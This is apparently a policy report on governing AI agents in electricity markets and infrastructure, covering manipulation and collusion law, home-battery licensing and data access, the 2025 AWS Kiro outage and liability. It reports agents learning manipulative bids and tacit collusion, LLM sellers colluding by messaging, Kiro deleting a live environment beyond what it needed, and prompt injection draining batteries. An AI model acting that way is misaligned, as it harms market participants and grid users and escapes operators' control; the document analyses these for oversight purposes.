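However, a generator's reason for rebidding may be true without being a good one. The Justice and Equity Centre's *Submission in response to the AER's consultation paper* (2026) argues that nobody can currently tell whether a generator had a legitimate reason to rebid or just wanted more profit.

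### Manipulation without a manipulator

In the United States, FERC's anti-manipulation rule prohibits fraud and deception in the electricity trades that FERC regulates. To prove a violation, FERC must show scienter, meaning that someone acted knowingly, intentionally or recklessly. Such a person is hard to identify when an AI agent finds the bidding strategy on its own.

Suppose a company sells 1,000 MWh under contracts tied to the day's closing price and tells its agent to maximise total profit. The agent learns by trial and error to buy 40 MWh just before the close at €10 per MWh more than the energy is worth. This costs €400 but raises the closing price by €2 per MWh, so the contracts pay €2,000 more. It would be a clear case of market manipulation if a trader had planned it, but nobody at the company did, and no email or phone call records a decision to mislead the market.

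One reply is to look for recklessness in the people who set up and oversee the agent. The company chose to reward the agent for profits on the contracts, and perhaps to let it trade freely near the close. If the company also ignored an alert about those trades, its conduct looks reckless. Once a manager understands the pattern and leaves the agent running, the company can hardly claim it didn't know. This reply is weaker for the first few days of trading if the company had tested its agent carefully.

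Regulators can also treat the agent's design as evidence of intent. ACER advises them that instructions on the design or code of an algorithm can help to prove it. In one of ACER's examples, a company designs an algorithm to place ten sell orders that are not meant to be carried out, so as to draw other traders' prices down before it buys. Nobody reacts and no trade takes place, but the company has still attempted manipulation because it designed the algorithm for that purpose. If the algorithm is a neural network trained on profit, no line of code will reveal such a purpose, as code written by a person can, but its reward and training records may show what the company encouraged.

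The EU mostly avoids the problem because it defines manipulation by its effects. An order can be manipulative if it gives, or is likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or if it secures the price at an artificial level. Intent matters mainly for attempts that fail. ACER therefore classes the 39 mistaken orders as manipulation, even though the company lost money on them. A company accused of securing an artificial price can defend itself by proving both that it had legitimate reasons and that it followed accepted market practice.

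Regulators must consider the degree of responsibility when they set a penalty, so this may be less harsh on honest mistakes than it seems. They can also order a company to give up its profits from a breach as well as fine it. In the contract example, a regulator could recover the €1,600 gain without treating the company as a deliberate cheat. This seems better for AI agents than the American approach, where the whole case depends on what somebody knew. Article 5a also lets a regulator act on missing controls without proving manipulation.

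### Whether agents learn to keep prices high

Tacit collusion is harder to deal with because it may involve neither deception nor an agreement. Each company keeps its price high because it expects the others to do the same and to retaliate if it undercuts them. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues found that simple pricing algorithms could learn to do this in a simulated market without communicating.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, tested whether it could happen with electricity by simulating four generators on a grid with seven connection points, where congestion can make prices differ by location. Each agent started its offers at the plant's true cost and chose how steeply they rose with output. At a cost of €20 and a slope of 40, for example, the offer would be about €40 at half output and €60 for the last megawatt. Each agent had data on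 its own sales and profit and on prices across the grid, but not on its rivals' bids.

The agents learned by trial and error over 100,000 rounds, which would take more than 11 years in an hourly market. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou repeated this for 18 scenarios that varied in demand, cost differences between plants, and whether the power lines had limits.

Without line limits, prices were generally only modestly above the competitive level. This makes sense because the plants could produce 157 megawatts in total and demand never exceeded 96, so buyers could do without any single plant. With line limits, markups were substantially higher, especially when demand was high and the plants had similar costs.

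High prices alone do not prove collusion, because a plant behind a congested line can charge more without anyone's cooperation. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou therefore picked three suspicious scenarios for closer tests:

- **Retaliation.** They forced one agent to chase immediate profit. In the two scenarios with low demand, rivals cut their offers until the deviation paid less, then gradually raised them again. In the scenario with medium demand, they did not retaliate.
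- **Short sight.** They retrained the agents with almost no memory or concern for future profit. The retaliation disappeared, but the bids did not consistently fall.
- **A price war.** They let the agents take turns choosing whatever paid best at that moment. With low demand, the first moves were profitable, but the agents generally ended up earning less than before.

Two scenarios were consistent with tacit collusion, while ordinary market power explained the third. The second test suggests that market power also explained much of why prices were high in the first two.

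The experiment has weaknesses as a model of real competition. During training, the part of the software that scored each agent's choices could use joint information about the market, which rival companies would not normally share, so the result may apply best to companies that rent agents from one supplier. The agents also could not bid below cost, so their errors could only push offers up, and they faced the same demand in every round. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou describe the results as an alarm bell rather than as conclusive.

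Language models can collude more directly, by exchanging messages. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) put five buyers and five sellers, all run by language models, in a 30-round simulated metals market. Sellers colluded significantly more when they could message each other. Mixing models from different companies did not always reduce collusion, although sellers run by Claude 3.7 Sonnet compromised with buyers more often than those run by GPT-4.1. Both models are now old, and a metals auction has no congested transmission lines. But a power exchange could still sensibly forbid rival bidding agents from messaging each other, and a company could log any messages its agent sends. Neither measure would stop collusion between agents that learn from prices alone, as those on the simulated grid did.

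Existing rules may cover some of this conduct without proof of collusion. Under ACER's guidance, a company that can influence the price may be manipulating the market if it offers available capacity above its marginal cost without a legitimate justification. A regulator can apply this test to a single company, but must estimate the plant's costs, including what the energy could have earned at another time, which is difficult for batteries and reservoirs.

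Market design can also limit the damage. Several American markets, including California's, replace a plant's offer with an estimate based on its costs when congestion leaves the plant with too little competition. This works equally well against collusion, ordinary market power and a badly trained agent. Congested areas are the right place to start because line limits had a large effect in the simulation. The Justice and Equity Centre has asked the Australian Energy Regulator to monitor the risk of implicit collusion in AI bidding.

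### Risks from interacting agents

Collusion is one of several risks when many agents trade with each other. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, examines a hypothetical smart grid and identifies four patterns: tacit collusion, herding among trading agents, chaotic markets caused by different kinds of agents reacting to each other, and communication between agents that nobody designed. The study explores scenarios rather than measuring how often these patterns occur, so it is useful as a list of what to test for.

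Herding can disrupt the grid even when each agent acts sensibly and stays within its own limits. Suppose fifty companies each have an agent that controls a 20-megawatt battery, and all the agents expect power to be cheap at one o'clock. They all start charging, which adds 1,000 megawatts of demand and raises the price from €10 to €90. The agents then all stop charging in response to the new price, leaving the grid with a sudden surplus.

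Darius and colleagues call behaviour emergent when it arises from the interaction of a system's parts and cannot be deduced from any single part. A company that tests its agent alone will therefore miss emergent behaviour. Article 5a requires each company to prevent its system from contributing to a disorderly market, but a company with one 20-megawatt battery cannot know what the other 49 will do. An exchange or system operator could test for emergent behaviour by simulating many copies of the most widely used agents in one market.

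To do so, it would first have to know which companies use the same agent. The algorithm codes that ACER will collect from October 2027 could show this, but only if companies renting the same product report a common code. If each company makes up its own, copies of the same agent will look like different algorithms.

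## Data sharing and remote control of home batteries, chargers and solar panels

An agent that trades with home batteries needs each household's permission to read data, such as how full the battery is, and separate permission to charge or discharge it. Restricting access to the data limits the agent's autonomy, because it can't plan well without it. But if the agent can still send commands, it will send them without knowing the battery's state. A household that withdraws permission to read the data should therefore also withdraw permission to control the battery.

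### One battery, from owner to market

In a hypothetical but typical case, a household in Leeds buys a battery that stores 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and discharges at up to 5 kilowatts.

1. **Owner.** She connects the battery to the internet, accepts the manufacturer's terms and sets aside 2 kWh for power cuts.
2. **Manufacturer's cloud.** The battery reports its charge to the manufacturer's servers, which can send it commands and new software.
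3. **Aggregator.** She signs a contract with an aggregator and approves the link in the manufacturer's app. The manufacturer gives the aggregator a token, a digital key that its agent presents with each request.
4. **Market.** The agent reads the charge of 20,000 such batteries and sells 60 megawatt-hours for the hour from six in the evening, or 3 kWh from each home.
5. **Grid operator.** The system operator counts on that energy when it balances the grid. At six the agent sends its command to the manufacturer's cloud, which passes it to the batteries.

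If the agent could not read the batteries' charge, it would have to assume a typical level. After a cloudy day, half the batteries might be empty. The aggregator would then deliver 30 megawatt-hours and pay imbalance charges on the other 30.

The token in step 3 may allow more than the aggregator needs. Tesla's developer interface has separate permissions for reading data from home energy products and for sending them commands. If a manufacturer offers only a combined permission, a company that only wants to forecast demand can also discharge the battery. Giving an agent the owner's password is worse, because the agent can then do everything she can, including cancelling her reserve for power cuts.

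### Who needs a licence in Great Britain

The British government plans to license companies that control household appliances remotely. It wants 10 to 12 gigawatts of flexible demand from consumers by 2030, according to the energy department's August decision on the scheme, *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (DESNZ, 2026). Ofgem, the energy regulator, will take applications from March 2027, and companies will need a licence from March 2028 if Parliament approves the regulations. Under the draft regulations, controlling load without a licence would be an offence, according to the UK government's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES)*.

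The plan defines two roles. A load controller creates a signal that controls an appliance's use of power, or changes such a signal to alter its effect. A flexibility service provider holds the contract with the household. The aggregator in Leeds would be both. The licence covers home batteries, private electric cars and their chargers, and heating equipment such as heat pumps, but not solar panels.

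| Message to the appliance | Example | Does the sender need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Stop charging until midnight | Yes |
| Constraint | Use no more than 5 kilowatts between five and seven | Yes |
| Incentive | Tomorrow's prices for each half-hour | No |

A technical specification now in development for sending instructions to appliances suits AI agents because the appliance sets the range of possible schedules, whatever software chooses among them. The appliance first sends the load controller the schedules it could follow. The load controller picks one within that range, and the appliance carries it out unless a safety limit or the owner overrides it.

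DESNZ's decisions on who needs a licence, which grid codes apply, cyber security and checks on commands do not mention AI. They mostly don't need to, because whether a company needs a licence depends on what it does to the signal, and both this test and the grid codes apply whatever software the company uses.

The licensing rules probably fail to cover some control through price incentives. DESNZ excludes a data platform that sends out prices without knowing how appliances are likely to respond. However, an agent that sends prices to 100,000 batteries every half-hour and records the results will soon be able to predict their response. It might learn, for example, that a price of 5p makes nearly all of them charge. It could then control them about as well with prices as with instructions. DESNZ does not address this case, and Ofgem's planned guide to the licence would be a good place to do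 so.

The government also intends to exempt load control that benefits only the consumer and provides no service to network companies or wholesale traders. This would cover, for example, a manufacturer whose cloud service charges each battery when its owner's tariff is low. Some companies had warned that manufacturers might otherwise remove smart features to avoid regulation. Their concern about the burden is fair, but the exemption depends on the purpose of the control, not its size. A manufacturer that optimises 100,000 batteries can switch 500 megawatts at once, and a mistake would affect the grid in the same way regardless of who was meant to benefit.

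Software updates can also change how a battery behaves. They need a licence only if they configure or change how the appliance responds to load control. One respondent wanted the licence to cover software updates.

### What a licensed company must do

Licence condition 10, the load control check, comes closest to a rule for agents. A load controller must assess how its instructions could affect appliances and the wider grid, use trusted and validated data, and look for irregularities. DESNZ says the controller must consider foreseeable risks and take reasonable steps, but need not prevent every bad outcome. Of the 25 organisations that responded on this condition, 14 agreed with the draft and six disagreed, partly because they found "unintended or adverse consequences" too broad.

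Some critics also pointed out that load controllers may be unable to see the state of the network. An aggregator's agent can check that each battery in Leeds holds enough charge, but it may lack the local network company's data showing that 300 of them share one transformer. For a useful check, the aggregator would therefore need data from the network company as well as from households.

Load controllers must also comply with the relevant sections of the Grid Code and the Distribution Code, which covers local networks. DESNZ leaves the bodies that run the codes to decide what those sections will require, and this has not been settled. The codes could limit how quickly one company may change its total load. Home chargers in Britain already have to wait a random time, normally up to ten minutes, so that thousands of them don't switch in the same second. This delay spreads out the reactions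 of agents responding to the same price, but it doesn't reduce the number that react.

Licensed companies below a 300-megawatt threshold will have 18 months to show that they meet a version of the government's Cyber Assessment Framework. Those licensed from the start will have until September 2029.

If Ofgem has not decided on a licence application within nine months, the applicant gets the licence automatically, so a company could be licensed before Ofgem has finished examining it. The rule protects businesses from having to stop work because of a backlog, and Ofgem is confident that it will decide in time. Even so, this is a much weaker check than the American review of remedial action schemes. Ofgem's *SSES Implementation Decision* (2026) includes a schedule on revoking licences, so Ofgem can also act after a licence is granted.

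### Large load controllers

A separate law, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would treat the largest load controllers as operators of an essential service, like companies that supply or transmit electricity. The UK government's *Large load controllers* gives the threshold as 300 megawatts of load to and from smart appliances. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the Bill as introduced counts all the load a company could control. An aggregator with 60,000 batteries of 5 kilowatts each would therefore reach the threshold even if its agent rarely used more than a tenth of them.

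Counting potential control is the right approach for agents, because a faulty or hijacked agent may use everything it can control. The threshold is also well below the 1,500 megawatts that the generator operators with shared control centres had overlooked in the US audits. Like the AI Act's test, however, it does not account for the risk from one agent that many companies share. Britain's system operator plans for a sudden loss of up to 1,800 megawatts, but seven companies that each controlled 290 megawatts with the same rented agent could together cause a larger loss. The Bill offers a partial remedy, since regulators might be able to designate the agent's supplier as a "critical supplier" and give it security duties equivalent to those of the companies it serves.

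According to DESNZ, no cyber-security regulation has previously covered this sector, and many load controllers rely more on ordinary IT than traditional energy companies do. The department has therefore written a separate version of the assessment framework for large load controllers. It put this version out for consultation in June in the UK government's *Large Load Controllers* (2026).

Regulated organisations would have to send a first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. The duty would cover significant incidents that had not yet interrupted any service, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The Bill is not yet law. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Bill is due back in the Lords on 7 December.

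This Bill has brought AI into the British plans. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, AI minister Narayan (2026) announced a specialist capability for major incidents involving agentic AI and said the government would consider how the Bill could better protect essential services. A week later the government tabled an amendment meant to help it learn how AI cyber-security incidents occur and prevent repeats. The details will come in secondary legislation after consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Because the amendment concerns security incidents, it may not help if an agent misreads a forecast and discharges 60,000 batteries at the wrong time.

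### Who may obtain the data in the EU

If the household were in Germany, the EU's Data Act (Regulation 2023/2854) would give the owner a right to the data her battery generates and let her tell the manufacturer to pass it to an aggregator. The Act's main rules have applied since September 2025.

The aggregator may use the data only for the purposes it has agreed with her, and must delete the data once it no longer needs them. It may not use them to develop a competing battery. The manufacturer also needs a contract with her to use data that are not personal. The Act bars the largest platforms, which EU law calls gatekeepers, from receiving data in this way. For example, an aggregator may run its agent on Google's cloud, but may not subcontract the service itself to Google.

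The Act gives a right to data but no right to control the device. The manufacturer has to disclose, for example, that the battery is 80% full, but the Act does not require it to accept the aggregator's command to discharge. A manufacturer that runs its own trading service could comply fully and still keep rival agents from controlling the battery.

Implementing Regulation 2023/1162 sets out a common model for giving companies access to electricity meter readings, both past and, where the meter allows it, near real-time. A "permission administrator" keeps a register of who has access, and customers can view and revoke their permissions. This works well for agents because one independent body knows which permissions are active. But the system covers only the meter. If a customer revokes an aggregator's access there, the token from the battery's manufacturer still works, and the agent can go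 on discharging the battery in a home whose consumption data it no longer receives.

### Clauses that bind an agent

The law leaves much of the detail to contracts. An agreement between the household, the manufacturer and the aggregator should contain at least seven clauses.

| Clause | Example for the battery | How software can enforce it | What happens if it exists only on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
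| Purpose | Only to trade the battery's spare energy | The manufacturer sends only the spare energy per half-hour | Detailed readings reveal when the home is empty |
| Read or write scope | Read the charge, discharge no more than 3 kWh a day | Separate tokens, and a limit inside the battery | A prompt injection can lead the agent to empty the battery |
| Onward sharing | No data to other companies without consent | A gateway blocks all destinations not on a list | The agent pastes readings into an outside model's prompt |
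| Retention | Delete readings after 90 days | Automatic deletion, including from the agent's memory | Copies survive in notes and backups |
| Training | No training of models on the data | Training programs cannot open the store that holds the data | The model keeps what it learned after the data are gone |
| Revocation | Access ends within an hour of her request | Tokens expire hourly unless the manufacturer renews them | The old token works until somebody remembers it |
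| Audit rights | She or a regulator may inspect every read and command | The manufacturer's cloud writes a log that the agent cannot alter | The aggregator's own account is the only evidence |

The purpose clause is the hardest to enforce because software can control who receives a reading but not what they later infer from it. The best protection is to send less data. An aggregator that needs only a forecast can work from a one-way copy of it, like the push-only feeds that the allied cyber-security agencies prefer for control networks.

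Breaches of the training clause are the hardest to undo. A company can delete a reading quickly, but the only sure way to remove its influence from a model is to retrain the model without it.

Revoking the agent's access may not stop a schedule the battery already holds. If the agent sends a command at 5:45 to discharge at 6:00 and the owner cancels at 5:50, the battery will still discharge. The manufacturer's cloud has to cancel the pending schedule as well as the access token, and return the battery to a default such as serving only its own household. The aggregator then has to replace the 3 kWh it sold, which is easy for one home but not if 10,000 owners leave after a news story.

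Limits on data retention can also conflict with the need for an audit trail. An investigator who wants to know why the agent discharged a battery in March needs the charge level the agent read at the time, but under a 90-day limit that reading would have been deleted by July. The aggregator could store the inputs to each decision under a code instead of the customer's name, and have a third party hold the key that links codes to names.

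### How much solar power can be reached remotely

Solar panels connect to the grid through inverters, which convert their direct current into alternating current. Many inverters report to their manufacturer's cloud, as the battery does. In its 2025 study *SUN:DOWN*, the security company Forescout found 46 new vulnerabilities in products from three large suppliers, Sungrow, Growatt and SMA. It estimated that an attacker who controlled 4.5 gigawatts of solar power could push the frequency of Europe's grid down to 49 hertz, the level at which operators must start disconnecting customers. Those 4.5 gigawatts were less than 2% of Europe's solar capacity of about 270 gigawatts.

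That share assumes that the panels are running at full output, which is the best case for the attacker. At half output the attacker would need about 9 gigawatts of capacity, or 3.3%, and at night there would be no output to cut. Even 3.3% is well within the reach of a large manufacturer's cloud. The Continental European grid holds reserves for a sudden loss of 3 gigawatts, so 4.5 gigawatts is a plausible figure for the loss an attacker would need to cause.

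Forescout was concerned with attackers, but an agent with legitimate access to the same cloud could cause the same loss by mistake. Britain's licence would not prevent this because it does not cover solar panels. DESNZ is open to extending the licence to other appliances once it has more evidence of the risks, and *SUN:DOWN* is a reason to start with inverters.

### Open data and concentrated control

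Open access to data helps competition. If only the manufacturer can read a battery's data, only its own service can offer the owner a good price. If a rival can read the data too, it can show the owner that it would have earned her, for example, £40 more last year, and she can switch. *Response to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero’s consultation*, by the British innovation centre Energy Systems Catapult, argues that licensing should target only companies that control load and should support innovation and competition.

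But more competition does not automatically spread out control. If ten aggregators reach the batteries through one manufacturer's cloud, an attack on that cloud still affects every battery, and attackers have ten more sets of tokens to steal. The sensible compromise is to let companies read battery data easily but restrict who can send commands. A company that misuses the data can invade a household's privacy, which is serious, but it can't cut off a city's power. Companies that send commands should need a licence, and the battery itself should reject commands outside its limits, because that protection still works if the cloud or the agent fails.

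The government is also considering an exemption for small load controllers. A company with 500 batteries controls only 2.5 megawatts, and a full licence could keep it out of the market. But many small companies may rent the same agent, so the exemption should depend on both the company's size and whose software sends the commands.

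## The 2025 Amazon cloud outage involving an AI coding agent

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other organisations, let an AI coding agent change a live system, and a service failed for 13 hours. This is one of the clearest public examples of an AI agent interrupting infrastructure. The outage did little damage, but Amazon and some of its staff disagree about what caused it, and the same disagreement could easily follow a blackout.

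### What happened

The agent, Kiro, is an Amazon product that writes software and can act on the systems that run it. In February 2026, the Financial Times cited four people familiar with the outage. According to GeekWire, they said engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes in mid-December, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

An environment is the set of servers, settings and connections on which a program runs. Rebuilding one from scratch is an ordinary repair in cloud computing. It does no harm on a test copy, but in a live environment customers lose the service until the rebuild is complete.

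The outage affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending. The service failed in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China, as Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh reported for Reuters on 20 February. Amazon replied that the event had not affected computing, storage or databases, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It called the outage brief but gave no duration in its reply.

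The Decoder reported that staff also described a second incident, involving another Amazon coding assistant, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so it seems to have been real.

### User error or AI error

A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without human intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon blamed a misconfigured role with overly broad permissions, and said any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same problem. According to The Decoder, Amazon called AI's involvement a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

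These accounts are largely compatible. Amazon is right that access control failed, because Kiro could not have deleted the environment with narrower permissions. But the permissions only made the deletion possible, and Kiro chose it. An experienced engineer with the same permissions might well have chosen a less destructive fix. A person could have made the same mistake, as Amazon argues, but its argument does not establish that a person would have been as likely to make it.

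Both accounts are also open to doubt, because the staff are anonymous and Amazon sells Kiro to customers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'We may be flying blind'*, reports that AWS itself published a paper in June 2026 warning that unsupervised agents tend to reason themselves into trouble. That warning makes "coincidence" harder to accept, although a general tendency can't show what happened in one case.

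### Permissions, approval, records and losses

Kiro worked with its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected because of a human error, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*. An engineer may need permission to delete a live environment in a rare emergency, but an agent that inherits her role also has that permission when she asks it to fix a minor fault. Separate agent identities and narrow permissions are meant to remove this weakness.

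Accounts of the approval process are harder to reconcile. The Verge reports that two people normally have to sign off changes made with Kiro, but The Decoder reports that no second approval was compulsory in this case. AWS told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default, and that users configure which actions it can take. Either the engineer had switched off these requests, which would be a bad setting, or somebody approved the deletion, which would be a failure of human oversight. The two problems need different remedies. The employee's remark about a lack of intervention suggests that the requests were switched off, but Amazon has not said which happened.

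The records could probably settle this. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Amazon's Correction of Error process for reviewing such events may well be thorough, but outsiders still can't find out what instruction Kiro received, which other repairs it considered or whether it asked permission, all of which the log would need to include to serve as an audit trail.

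Customers in the affected region bore the direct loss, since they could not use Cost Explorer to check their spending. The loss was probably small because the tool only displays costs and does not run customers' operations. Amazon paid for the repair. Neither side has reported any compensation, and suppliers' contracts usually limit what they owe.

### Safeguards and the outages of March 2026

After the December outage, Amazon made peer review compulsory for access to live systems. The Stack points out that AWS did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers an agent's access. These details matter because one engineer could review another's access in the morning, and the agent could then use that access all day without anyone reviewing a deletion it makes.

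*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website then had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026. On 2 March, wrong delivery times at checkout led to about 120,000 lost orders. On 5 March, an outage of about six hours led to another 6.3 million lost orders. NDTV, citing internal documents that Business Insider obtained, reports that Q contributed to the 2 March incident and that the 5 March outage followed a change that had skipped the formal documentation and approval process.

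According to the Financial Times, an internal document prepared for a meeting about the incidents originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but the reference was deleted before the meeting. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

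These failures were in the retail business, so they did not directly test the new rule at AWS, but they do show how such a rule can be bypassed. The 5 March change went live without approval, which means the release software did not block it. A compulsory review has to be a technical barrier, like the compulsory checks in Xia's experiments, or people will skip it when they are in a hurry.

In the wiki case, the tool only gave advice. A person carried out the change, with a person's permissions, and part of the website still failed. The European Commission's draft guidelines exclude several advisory grid tools from the high-risk class partly because an operator makes the decision. This incident is evidence against relying on the operator's decision as a safeguard.

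Amazon responded with a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 important retail systems. Engineers had to document each change and get two people to review it before release. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* also reports Amazon's denial that it introduced approval rules specifically for AI-assisted work. Both can be true, because the reset appears to depend on how important the system is, regardless of who or what wrote the change. That is a sensible basis for a rule because engineers don't have to argue about how much of a change came from AI.

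Kiro's developers now use the agent more cautiously. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how the agent investigates alarms on the team's live systems with read-only access to their AWS accounts. About 97% of its tool calls only read data. The system logs every step, and each claim in a diagnosis links to the query behind it. In one case the agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds after a night-time alarm, and the engineer on call decided what to do. An agent can evidently help in an emergency without permission to delete anything.

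AWS is also selling an alternative to constant human approval. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 the company released a preview of Greenlight, which lets customers write rules for an agent and uses mathematical proof to verify that the agent will stay within them. A proof covers every case, not just those somebody thought to test. Greenlight would have prevented the December outage if somebody had written a rule against deleting live environments. If the rules had only repeated the engineer's permissions, the proof would have confirmed that Kiro was allowed to do what it did. Verification is harder for a power grid because a rule such as "no line above its limit" depends on a model of the network. In Rafy's tests, a checker with wrong line limits approved unsafe commands.

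### Why attribution is hard

The AI Incident Database's *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026) appears under an incident heading that describes Kiro as "reportedly implicated", which is about as much as the evidence supports. Other records are worded less carefully. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), a machine-written entry in a public AI incident monitor, attributes the March outages to AI-assisted code and includes AWS among the services affected. Amazon denies both points. A regulator who used such entries to estimate how often AI causes outages would partly be counting press reports.

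A run of failures in the United States in November 2026 led to similar confusion. On 18 November, Mathis (2026) published an article about them headlined *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* The organisations and officials gave more ordinary causes, as Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*.

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
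|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Outlook, Teams and other services | A failed server upgrade, traced to a hidden defect in a network fix from the summer |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Its network, which stopped departures nationwide for over four hours | A malfunction |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments, which were delayed | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | Apple Music, the App Store and AppleCare | An internal update |
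| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified information | Maintenance, during which some patched systems did not restart |

The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyber-attack or of a link between the failures, and Microsoft ruled out AI agents as the cause of its outage. The other companies gave the Associated Press no further comment, so it is unclear from their statements whether AI tools played a role.

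AI may still have contributed indirectly to the NSA outage. AI tools had helped to find security flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that patching after the PHP alert had stopped some systems from coming back up. Whether this counts as an AI-related outage depends on how far back one traces the causes, but the link is probably too remote to matter for governing agents, because Clayton did not suggest that an agent had changed the NSA's network. Microsoft's failure shows the risk of keeping too few records, since an investigator who kept only the logs from November would have missed a defect introduced in the summer.

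Conventional automation also causes large outages. *Amazon says software problem was at root of huge Internet outage* (Soper and Gillum, 2021) reports that an automated program at AWS set off failures in December 2021 that reached Disney's parks and Netflix. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* contrasts the Kiro event with a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025, which came from a bug in automation software. Both outages were far more disruptive than the Kiro event, in which one region lost Cost Explorer. Fixed programs with wide access can do great damage, so the danger would remain without the AI.

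A company could test the "coincidence" claim by labelling every change with the person or agent that made it, then comparing their outage rates. Amazon has published no such figures. Suppose agents make 4,000 of the 10,000 changes in a year, and 20 changes cause outages. If agents made eight of those 20, their outage rate is 0.2%, the same as for people. If they made 14, their rate is 0.35%, against 0.1% for people. The company would have to compare similar changes, because agents may get the easier work.

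### Rolling back software and restoring power

Cloud engineers can usually undo a bad change. They keep the previous version, release the new one to a few servers first and switch back if errors rise. Deletion is more dangerous than most changes because it can destroy what engineers would go back to. Amazon has not explained why recovery took 13 hours. A rollback also does not recover everything. Restoring Amazon's website in March did not bring back the orders it had already lost.

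Grid operators may be able to reverse an agent's command but not its consequences. Suppose an agent wrongly opens one of two lines that supply a district. A dispatcher can close it again within seconds if the other line holds. If the second line overloads and trips before then, the district loses power, and closing a switch will not restart a factory's furnace or help a patient whose ventilator has stopped. Recovery from a wide blackout is also slow. Most power stations need outside electricity to start, so operators begin with the few that don't and reconnect customers in blocks, keeping supply and demand balanced.

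Utilities that classify an agent's actions by reversibility, as the allied agencies advise, should judge the consequences of a command rather than the command itself. Disconnecting a power line at night with plenty of spare capacity might need no approval, while the same command on a hot afternoon would need a dispatcher's approval.

Testing is also easier in cloud computing, because engineers can often build a close copy of a live environment. Grid engineers have to rely on simulators, especially for rare conditions such as a heatwave on the main grid.

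The Amazon case applies most directly to control-room software. If a utility's engineer asked a coding agent to fix a slow alarm display, the agent might delete and recreate the server's environment. Power would keep flowing, but the dispatchers would have no alarms until the rebuild finished, and a line could overload without their noticing. NERC's rule on changes, CIP-010-4, might not help, because a server rebuilt with the same software would still match its recorded baseline. It would be safer to let the agent work only on a test copy and have a person install the result while a second alarm server keeps running.

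## Who pays when an agent causes an outage

Amazon's outage in December 2025 led to no known compensation claims, but a blackout would lead to some. Whether a victim receives compensation depends heavily on where the blackout happens and whether the victim is a person, a business or a direct customer of the utility.

A hypothetical outage illustrates the differences. A utility's engineers build an AI agent on a language model rented from a supplier and put it into service in March 2028. On a hot afternoon that July, the agent takes a transformer out of service. It has underestimated the load on a second transformer, which overloads and trips. A factory and 20,000 homes lose power for six hours while engineers inspect the equipment.

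The table follows four kinds of victim, with losses in euros or dollars depending on the place.

| Victim | Loss | EU Product Liability Directive | New York, claim against the utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 households with spoiled food | 50 each | Yes, if the agent was defective | Only for gross negligence |
| A tenant who falls on her building's dark stairs | 80,000 | Yes, if the agent was defective and caused the fall | No, even for gross negligence |
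| The factory | 300,000 for a damaged machine and 600,000 for lost production | No, but national law may help | Only for gross negligence |
| 100 factory workers who lose a shift | 150 each | No | No |

### Software as a product in the EU

Product liability is strict, so a manufacturer pays for damage from a defective product even if it was careful. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a law from 1985. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Software, including software that runs in the cloud, now counts as a product.

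A company that develops a product for its own use is also a manufacturer, so the utility is liable for its agent. The model's supplier is liable as well if a defect in the model made the agent defective. A victim can then claim full compensation from either company. If the utility had bought a finished agent, the vendor would be the manufacturer, and victims could normally sue the utility only under national law.

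The old rules still apply to an agent that entered service before 9 December 2026. But a substantial modification creates a new product in law, even if it comes from a software update or the AI's own learning, according to the explanatory recitals of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), an earlier print of the same law. Replacing the model in an old agent could therefore bring it under the new rules.

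Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the sale. They lose this defence for software they still control, which includes any product they can update. If the supplier updates its model on 1 July and the new version handles load data worse, it cannot avoid liability by showing that the earlier March version worked. The same applies if the defect is a missing safety update. The manufacturer also cannot argue that the agent learned the behaviour by itself because, under the recitals, a manufacturer is responsible for designing a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

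### How the tenant proves her claim

The tenant has to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The wrong command alone may not prove a defect, because a good dispatcher who saw the same false reading might have given the same command. She also has no access to the agent's records.
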